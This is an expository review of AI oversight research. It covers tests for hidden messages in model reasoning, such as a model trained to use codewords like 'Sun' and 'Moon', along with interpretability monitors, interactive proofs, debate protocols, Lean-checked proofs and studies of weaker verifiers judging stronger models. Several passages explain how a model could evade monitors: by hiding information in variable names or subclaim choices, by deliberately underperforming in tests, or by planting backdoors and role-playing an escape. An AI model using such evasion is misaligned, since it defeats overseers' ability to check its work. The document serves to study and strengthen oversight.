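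Re-running a model tests whether somebody interfered with its output, not whether the model is honest. The model that wrote sceptical summaries for Welsh applicants would write them again in a re-run, so the two versions would match. Rinberg and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their scheme offers no protection if the model reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour.

### Comparing what two readers gain from a text

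A hidden message usually has a purpose, so it should help somebody do something. Anwar and colleagues proposed looking for this help instead of for traces in the text. They compare a Receiver, who may be able to read the hidden message, with a Sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the code. Both attempt the same task with the text and without it, and the researchers calculate:

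gain = best score with the text − best score without it

steganographic gap = Receiver's gain − Sentinel's gain

normalised gap = steganographic gap ÷ Receiver's gain.

Suppose the Receiver and the Sentinel are both right 50% of the time without the text, and the text raises the Receiver's score to 90% and the Sentinel's to 60%. The gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means that three quarters of the Receiver's gain is unavailable to the Sentinel.

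The method does not need a sample of innocent texts, which an overseer of a model's written reasoning does not have. In principle it also works against exact hiding, because the Receiver has the key and may act on what he reads.

In one of the main experiments, a language model had to track a coin through a series of flips and report which side was up at the end. Anwar and colleagues trained one version to use codewords in its reasoning, with "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. This version was both the sender and the Receiver, since it wrote the reasoning for its own use. The reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 points. A Sentinel that had learned no codewords gained almost nothing from the same text, so the normalised gap was 0.92. A Sentinel that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29. When the Sentinel was identical to the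 Receiver, the gap was about zero.

More computing power can partly make up for not knowing the code. In a test with the two-word code, Sentinels that reasoned about the text for longer worked out the codewords more often, and the gap shrank. This works with a simple code, but longer reasoning would not break a well-designed cipher. A paraphraser trained to reduce the gap without changing the Receiver's answers nearly eliminated it by making the coded reasoning understandable to the Sentinel.

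The method found a gap for all six signals in the loan summaries, including the two that survived aggressive paraphrasing. The gaps ranged from 27 to 52 points, but the largest was partly an error because the Sentinel had learned from summaries in a different style and was right about only 48% of those with distinctive headings. After it rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which reduced the gap from 52 points to 35.

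A less able Sentinel causes the same difficulty, because it may gain little from a text simply by failing to understand it. The error can also go the other way. In another experiment, a small model gained more than the Receiver from lightly enciphered reasoning because it had done worse without help, so the gap was negative. Anwar and colleagues suggest testing several Sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with the most capable ones is better evidence of a hidden message. But an overseer of the strongest available model may have no equally capable model to trust as a Sentinel.

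The method rests on three assumptions. First, the overseer can intercept the text and show it to both readers. Second, the overseer can safely test what they do with it, for example by running a model's program on an isolated computer. Third, the hidden message affects behaviour during the test. All three are reasonable for a model's reasoning about a single question, but the third fails if the message concerns something the Receiver will do next month.

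The choice of task matters too. A hidden message about an escape does not help anyone predict a coin toss, so a test using coin tosses would show no gap. Anwar and colleagues proved that for any finite list of tasks, there can be a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them. The test will show no gap if it leaves out a fact needed to use the message. For example, a hidden "yes" is useless to a prisoner who has not heard the question. A Receiver that deliberately does badly in the test would also hide the gap.

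### Reading a model's internal activity

The warden sees only finished letters, but a company that runs a language model can also record the numbers the model computes while producing each token. A monitor that uses these numbers might show that the model is relying on an applicant's nationality even if its summary never mentions it.

One tool for this, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Researchers build it by measuring how small changes at an intermediate layer affect what comes later, then averaging over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy measurements that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduced this problem by sorting the internal states into groups, measuring each group separately and giving little weight to groups with poor readouts. Their version revealed the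 intermediate results in a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present the work as preliminary.

Such tools are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In such cases, a model does not need a code to conceal its reasoning, because the reasoning an overseer wants to read may never appear in the text.

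Lindsey writes that this trend makes it more urgent to deploy, improve and evaluate monitors of internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with poorly understood limits, and adds that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

It is hard to check whether a monitor has interpreted a model's internal activity correctly. A company that re-runs a reply can compare the new output with the original, but it has no similar reference for checking the monitor's interpretation. Researchers can train a model to conceal a particular fact and test whether the monitor finds it, but a monitor that passes may still fail on a model that came to conceal something in another way, just as a detector trained on images from one camera can fail on images from another.

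## Proofs that a weak verifier can check a strong prover, 1985 to 2026

In the undetectability proofs, the warden cannot succeed however hard he studies a letter. Over roughly the same period, other theorists proved how much a weak verifier can achieve by asking questions. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with modest computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. Honest answers convince the verifier of a true claim, but any strategy for defending a false claim has only a small probability of success.

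### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced around 1990, shows how a weak verifier can check a strong prover. Take the formula g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1. A prover claims that the values of g add up to 11 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the claim is true. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

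The prover first adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 7x + 2. The verifier checks that the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 11, then picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 4. The formula gives 30, so the prover must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 30. It sends 12y + 9 as the formula for g(4, y), and the verifier checks the sum again and picks a random y, say 7. The formula gives 93. No variables remain, so the verifier works out g(4, 7) directly, gets 93 as well, and accepts.

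The table compares this with a prover that falsely claims a total of 12.

| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 11 | 12 |
| First message | 7x + 2 | 8x + 2 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 9 = 11 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Value at x = 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Second message | 12y + 9 | 16y + 9 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 9 + 21 = 30 | 9 + 25 = 34 |
| Value at y = 7 | 93 | 20 |
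| Verifier's own value of g(4, 7) | 93, accept | 93, reject |

The lying prover cannot send 7x + 2, because its values add up to 11. It has to send a different formula of the form ax + b, and two different formulas of that form agree for at most one value of x. The random x has at most a 1 in 101 chance of being that value. Otherwise the prover enters the second round with another false claim and faces the same odds. Over both rounds, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

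The verifier's random choices must be unpredictable. A prover that knew in advance that x would be 4 could send 79x + 17. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, and its value at 4 is 30, the true value. The prover could answer honestly from then on, and the verifier would accept the false total.

The verifier could have added up the four terms itself. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier would need only 100 short messages and one calculation of g. If no variable appears squared or to a higher power, using a prime above 10¹⁸ instead of 101 keeps the chance of accepting a false total below 1 in 10¹⁶.

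Sums of this kind can express questions in logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A list of logical conditions becomes a formula that equals 1 for every solution and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the solutions. A prover can use this to show that a puzzle has no solution, which no single example could demonstrate. Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. Theorists call this class PSPACE and the class of problems with interactive proofs IP, so the result is known as IP = PSPACE.

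### Replacing the algebra with an opponent

Sum-check requires calculating g at values such as 4 and 7, although the original question involves only 0 and 1. Human judgment can't be extended to other values in this way. A person can decide whether a clause in a contract is fair, but nobody has a formula for that person's verdicts that could take 4 as an input. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false when computations can consult a "black box" such as a human judge.

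In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge, with each model trained to win. The judge does not have to search for errors in a model's argument, because pointing them out helps the opponent win.

Suppose one model claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. It has to split this count between the two halves of the range, and it claims 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above. Its opponent disputes the 11. The first model then splits the 11 into 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100, and the opponent disputes the 5. After a few more rounds, the first model has to claim that a particular number, such as 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and the opponent wins. If the claim covered all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take about 100 rounds, and the judge would still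 only have to check some additions and test one number.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, a judge with feasible computing power can get the right answer from a debate between perfect players. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only about log n bits of the debate, where n is the size of the question. For example, suppose the debate is about a calculation made up of a million simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute, then 3 more to see its two inputs and its output.

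Both theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent has to know how many primes each half contains, which is far harder than testing a single number. Irving and colleagues presented the mathematics as an analogy and expected experiments to settle whether debate works in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the results so far as mixed.

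### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, whose factors nobody has published. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that it is not prime, so one of the two statements must be false. But the honest debater can't say which one, because that would be a step towards finding the factors, which is infeasible. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and almost every statement the judge checks will be true.

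This trick might not fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. Barnes and Christiano were more concerned about what happened when people debated physics questions, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could build a similar argument out of ordinary claims. The debater would choose a supporting claim that was probably true if the answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if it was wrong, then defend that claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about once in 1,000 attempts. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false claim, but neither debater needs to know which one it is.

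A long honest argument looks much the same to the judge as a long flawed one. In both cases one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and the step the judge checks turns out to be correct. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

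### Writing out every step

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, one debater writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater repeats the work and points to a step where its result differs. The judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest side needs roughly T × log T operations, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed, however large T is.

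This version assumes a person always gives the same answer to the same question. The researchers also covered judgments that vary. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and estimates that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If its opponent disputes the estimate, the judge asks human raters, and the first model wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

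Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long task, so the theorem applies only if shifting every judgment's probability by up to one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most K points. The number of human judgments then grows with K² but not with the length of the task. The right side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable.

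The number of ratings is fixed but can be very large. Even when K is 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million, because the judge has to detect errors as small as 1/600 in the disputed estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also gave a computer-checked proof of the theorem with different constants.

The method also works only if there is an argument that humans can check and the model can produce. An experienced doctor may be right to be 90% confident in a diagnosis but unable to write down steps that would convince a layperson. The theorem assumes that both models can predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments are a sound standard, so it doesn't cover questions on which people are consistently wrong.

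### Estimating where the flaw might be

Writing everything out gives up the main advantage of the original proposal, in which the debaters explore only a small part of a huge argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep that advantage by changing the opponent's task. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims. An estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

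Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is only 10 points too low. If the prover splits that subclaim into ten more in the same way, the error shrinks to about 1 point. Rewards depend on the size of the error, so the prover gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

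An honest prover has to earn more than a dishonest one for training to favour honesty, and the main theorem gives conditions for this. It uses a number ρ that measures how fragile an argument is. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing. With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover that can answer all of them earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover there is also an estimator that limits its average reward to

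(share of questions the prover answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power. With ρ = 2 and three levels, honesty earns at least 1/16, or 0.0625. A prover that answers only half of the questions correctly earns at most 0.031 + η, so a margin of 0.01 is enough to make honesty pay better.

The estimator needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power, but that multiple grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level. One factor in the formula is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure in the proof requires the right answers, so nobody could use it to build the estimator, and training would have to produce one another way.

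The fragility of the argument matters even more. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if 10 of those 40 are wrong, which gives ρ = 4. But in a proof with 100 steps, one mistake can ruin the conclusion. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, yet the proof always fails, so ρ is 100. The estimator can then win against a correct proof by assigning a slightly low probability to every step. The protocol rejects fragile arguments whether they are right or wrong. This is safe, but it prevents some true answers from winning.

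Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep this kind of debate for less exact evidence. Their own theorem shows why machine checking is attractive, since an earlier version had a mistake in the definition of fragility, which three researchers found and corrected before the July 2026 version.

### Proofs that a small program can check

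Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check each step. Its kernel is a small program that applies fixed rules of logic to accept or reject a proof. This check doesn't require understanding how anyone found the proof or why it works, so the generator can be far more capable than the verifier.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by an internal AI model, together with a Lean version. Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns problems with many constraints, such as colouring the points of a network when the colour at one end of a link determines the colour required at the other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) roughly describes it as the claim that such problems can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable. With enough colours, for example, it is as hard as any problem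 in NP to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies 99% of the links from networks where none satisfies even 1%.

The Lean kernel could check the proof, although Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that apparently nobody had yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

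The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to check that this statement expresses the conjecture. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but forgets to write that the two numbers must be prime. The resulting statement would be trivial to prove, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would establish nothing about primes. In a complicated subject, such a mistake could be hidden in one of the definitions that the statement depends on. Checking the statement and its definitions is still much less work than checking the whole proof.

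OpenAI published 372 results that day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI warned that some of the results that had no Lean version might have problems (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Without a Lean version, a reader still has to understand the argument to know whether it is right.

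### Checking a claim and noticing a hidden property

These theorems are compatible with the proofs that hidden messages can be undetectable, because the two kinds of verifier have different tasks. In sum-check, the verifier knows exactly what the prover is claiming and dictates the form of every answer. It rejects if an answer has the wrong form or if the prover fails to convince it. In steganography, the prisoner claims nothing about her letter and writes it however she likes, and the warden lets it through unless he finds something wrong with it.

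If a message is perfectly hidden, the verifier has no claim about the letter's text that he could ask the sender to prove, because the same text could come from someone with nothing to hide. The difference is in how the sender chose the words. A verifier can check that only by fixing the rules for choosing them beforehand, as a company does when it logs a model's random seed. Sending a reply then amounts to claiming that it is the right one for that prompt and seed.

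If the hiding program uses a short key, a suitable claim does exist, namely that none of the possible keys would reveal a properly formed message in the letter. This is true of nearly every long innocent letter and false of any stego letter. By IP = PSPACE, a prover with unlimited computing power could convince even a weak warden that an innocent letter is innocent. But an innocent prisoner has no feasible way to rule out all those keys, so the warden cannot demand this proof from everyone who writes a letter.

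Debate would help only if the critic had the secret key, because a critic without it would be no better able than the warden to detect a hidden message. A second prisoner who had the key and stood to gain from exposing the first could give it to the warden, who would then decode the letter himself.

A correct proof can carry a hidden message. Lean accepts a proof whatever names its author gives the variables, so a model could encode information in those names without affecting the check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list a similar weakness in their own protocol, where debaters might hide information in their choice of subclaims.

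An overseer who asks an AI system for a sorting program can also ask for a proof that the program sorts every list correctly. Asking for a proof that it does nothing harmful is much harder, because the overseer first has to define harm precisely enough to use in a proof. Without such a definition, the overseer has to examine the model's inputs or outputs, and there the stronger side again has the advantage. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves under cryptographic assumptions that for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

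## Weaker models judging stronger ones, 2024 to 2026

Most answers from AI models come without a proof that a small program can check, so developers increasingly use another language model to judge whether they are right. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works. It tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o, using each as both generator and verifier. Nobody had trained the generators to win these verifiers' approval, and such training can make errors harder to catch.

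The mathematics test had 2,347 problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. Each generator attempted every problem 64 times, and the verifiers judged a sample of the attempts. A verifier received the problem and one attempt, but not the correct answer. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict.

### Stronger generators make less visible mistakes

A Qwen2.5-72B verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it never rejected a right answer, its detection error would be 16% for the weaker generator and 41.5% for the stronger one. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the stronger generator was not judged on a harder set of problems.

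Weak generators often make arithmetic slips, contradict themselves or never reach an answer. A verifier can notice such faults without solving the problem. Strong generators more often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. For example, when asked for every number x with x² = 5x, a weak model might write that 5 × 5 = 20, while a strong one might divide both sides by x, get x = 5 and confirm that 25 = 25. Dividing by x loses the solution x = 0, but nothing after that step looks wrong.

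A stronger generator also makes fewer mistakes, but the number that get past the verifier may not fall much. If a weak generator got 600 of 1,000 answers wrong and a strong one got 200, then at the rejection rates above the verifier would let through 192 wrong answers from the weak generator and 166 from the strong one.

Verifiers accepted most correct answers, whichever model wrote them, but often rejected them when the problem was hard. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results, which fails when their own solution is wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

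### Where a stronger verifier adds little

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers. On mathematics problems that the generators solved 40% to 50% of the time, verifiers' accuracy rose steadily with their ability. On problems that the generators solved only 10% to 30% of the time, verifiers' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, when guessing would give 50%.

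Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the small Qwen2.5-7B as filters that discard every answer they judge wrong. With strong generators, neither filter raised the share of right answers among those left by more than about 10 percentage points. The gains were similarly small on very easy and very hard problems.

Filtering helped weaker generators more. On one set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points. This is useful for saving money, but an overseer needs the most help with strong generators, where filtering helped least.

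### Rating the two sides separately

Zhou's generators were trying to be right. Engels and colleagues studied generators with instructions to defeat the verifier, in four games. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess, and gave each model one rating as a verifier and another as a generator. If the verifier's rating is V and the generator's is G, the verifier wins with probability

1 ÷ [1 + 10^((G − V)/400)].

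Equal ratings give 50%, and a verifier 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. They expected ratings to be flat among models too weak to play the game, rise with ability above that level, and flatten again once models play so well that more ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. In a simple counting game, the ratings roughly followed this pattern.

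In the rising part, the slopes determine which side gains as models improve. Suppose the generator's rating rises by one point for each point of general ability and the verifier's by half a point. If both models gain 200 points of general ability, the generator gains 100 points on the verifier. A verifier that used to win half the games would then win 36%.

| Game | As general ability rises | Verifier's success at a 400-point gap |
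|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding a hidden culprit | Detection improves faster than deception | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, a search for planted flaws | Generators improve faster than verifiers | 10.0% |
| Wargames, a role-played AI escape | Verifiers improve, generators hardly do | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in Debate is right 50% of the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher figure is not directly comparable with theirs. Wargames has the lowest rate despite its favourable slopes, because success also depends on how far apart the two ratings start.

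In Backdoor Code, stronger generators had an advantage mainly because they programmed better, so more of their planted flaws worked. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection.

The success rates in the table assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which each model that passes inspection oversees a somewhat stronger one. Suppose the final generator is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, both kinds of rating rise one for one with ability, and the first overseer is 300 rating points behind the final generator. Direct oversight then succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each step succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the chance of overall success to 16%, because every step has to succeed.

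The estimates for a 400-point gap also depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

### Why a monitor falls short

A success rate does not tell an overseer whether a more capable verifier would help. Xu addresses this by splitting a monitor's error into three parts. The total variation distance, TV, sets the lowest error that the evidence allows. Let TV_K be the largest difference between harmless and harmful outputs that a monitor could pick out using only what it knows. TV_K can't exceed TV, and

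detection error = ½ (1 − TV) + ½ (TV − TV_K) + remainder.

The first term is the error that no monitor can avoid with this evidence. The second comes from knowledge the monitor lacks, and the rest comes from failing to use the evidence and knowledge it has.

In Xu's experiment, an assistant sometimes gives a user another customer's details. The experiment included a case for each part. The table shows the models' average errors in percentage points.

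| Leaked value | Total error | Evidence | Knowledge | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks just like the user's own | about 50 | 50 | 0 | about 0 |
| Always one particular plausible value, unknown to the monitor | 50.2 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Wrong type, such as a blood group for an address | 39.1 | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |

In the second case, a monitor given the particular value would have made no errors. In the last case, the models already had information about what an address looks like but mostly failed to use it. Telling them to check the type closed 61% of the gap for the seven models Xu tested both ways. About 16 points of the gap remained, and Xu leaves open whether a more capable model or better instructions would close it. The same instruction made no difference when the leaked value looked like the user's own, as the TV limit requires.

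Each part of the error has a counterpart in steganalysis. Under perfect security, the whole error comes from the evidence. Cover-source mismatch is a case of missing knowledge. Poor use of the evidence accounts for at least 10.7 points of the ALASKA runner-up's error, since the winner did that much better with the same training images.

The split is harder to apply outside an experiment. Xu controlled how the leaks arose and so knew TV exactly, but nobody can calculate it for most of what AI systems write. Drawing the line between knowledge and use also takes some judgement. It is safe to assume that a language model has learned what an address looks like, but less safe to assume it has learned every kind of security flaw.

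In Zhou's mathematics problems, the evidence part is zero, because a wrong final answer always differs from the right one. The fall in rejections from 68% to 17% therefore came from the verifier's knowledge and its use of the evidence. A verifier that relies on slips and contradictions has fewer clues when the generator stops making these mistakes, but a verifier that could solve the problem would still catch every wrong answer.

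### Giving the monitor a second run

When a leaked address looks like the user's own, the monitor needs more evidence. It can get this from a second run, in which the service changes other customers' data and repeats the request. If the address in the reply changes, it came from another customer's record. Xu tested monitors with and without a rule to compare the values. The table shows average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

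| Evidence | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, with an imagined second run |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's stored record | 68.2% | 100% |

The imagined second run was useless because it matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among the four possible values. The models usually repeated the value they had already seen. When Xu offered "cannot verify" as an answer, monitors with only one run chose it in 12.6% of cases, although it was right in all of them. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless replies.

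The overseer also has to decide which parts of the two runs to compare. A language model words its replies differently each time, so most differences are harmless. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but flagged 75.7% of harmless replies. Similarly, the chi-square test missed OutGuess because OutGuess left traces only in properties the test did not measure.

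The method worked less evenly on a second problem, sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. Here the second run repeats the question with the opposite opinion. Average accuracy was 83.9%, but GPT-4o-mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50%. An overseer would therefore have to test a monitor separately on each problem.

### Checking proofs with the models of 2026

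Newer models are much better at some kinds of checking. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4 scored 74% at telling correct proofs from broken ones, and Opus 4.5 scored 99%. When the models also had to explain in detail why the correct proofs worked, their scores fell to 36% and 74%.

Models still have trouble judging harder proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge 888 university-level proofs that other models had written and experts had marked. The table also shows how well each model wrote undergraduate-level proofs itself.

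| Model | Own proofs correct | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Opus 4.8 wrote almost three times as many correct proofs as gpt-oss-120b, but as verifiers both had a detection error of about 33%. GPT-5.5's was about 24%. These figures are for difficult cases, because the researchers chose proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

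That smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, wrote only 27% of the undergraduate proofs correctly. Kong and colleagues trained a version of it on about 2,000 proofs marked by experts and 1,200 repaired ones. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On proofs not used in training, this system checked proofs better than GPT-5.5. A model far weaker at writing proofs can therefore be better at checking them, at least when the training examples resemble the proofs it checks.

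Better instructions can achieve some of this without training. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on olympiad proofs and found average accuracy ranging from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models mostly erred by accepting flawed proofs. Some repeated the flawed argument and approved it, while others filled a gap in the proof themselves without counting it as an error.

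The researchers developed 12 sets of instructions. Under one, the verifier looks for a simple counterexample to every lemma; under another, it tries to repair the proof and rejects it if it needs repairs. With all 12 sets together, gpt-oss-120b identified 137 of 140 errors, compared with 108 for the strictest set alone. Some sets rejected many correct proofs, so Naik and colleagues built a second system that takes 12 verdicts and accepts a proof if at least eight are favourable. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the leading models in the study.

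A general instruction to look for errors may help much less. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), such an instruction raised the share of known errors that two older models found in scientific manuscripts from 12.1% to 22.2%. Capable models can also skip a necessary check. In one *VerifierBench* (2026) task, models had to verify that an AI agent had changed only the location in a user's profile. Claude Opus 4.8 did not adequately check that the name and email address were unchanged, and accepted 12 of 18 wrong results. Kimi K3 checked both fields and accepted two of the wrong results.

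### Shared blind spots and outside critics

Running a verifier several times helps only if the runs make different mistakes. If each run has an independent 40% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of eight runs will catch it 98% of the time. But if every run catches the same 40% of flaws and misses the rest, eight runs do no better than one. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that verifiers from the same family can overlook the same flaws.

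A verifier may also share the generator's blind spots, most obviously when it checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images, without telling the verifiers which model had written each answer. The verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

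A second model can point the judge to a possible mistake. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate when the judge could see all the material. Elasky and colleagues tried newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, another copy endorsed or criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. They compared this setup with one in which the judge received only the proposer's output, using a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

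The critic raised the judge's score by 15.7 points when Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and by 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. A third pairing gained 7 to 14 points, depending on the instructions, and the other two showed no measurable gain. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of the cases reviewed without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reviewed with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an overseer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

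The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This suggests that the judge, like Xu's monitors, mainly needed to be shown where to look.

Weaker models may also be reliable judges of individual steps. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026) asked models to prove that pairs of programs behave the same way. GPT-6.1-Sol produced acceptable proofs for 188 of 200 tasks, and GPT-6-Luna for 81. Yet on the small claims within their proofs, GPT-6.1-Sol agreed with an automated logic solver 99.98% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna 98.23%. This is encouraging for protocols such as debate, which reduce a dispute to one small claim. However, the models were judging claims from their own proofs, and high agreement is easy to reach if nearly all the claims are true.

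### People as judges

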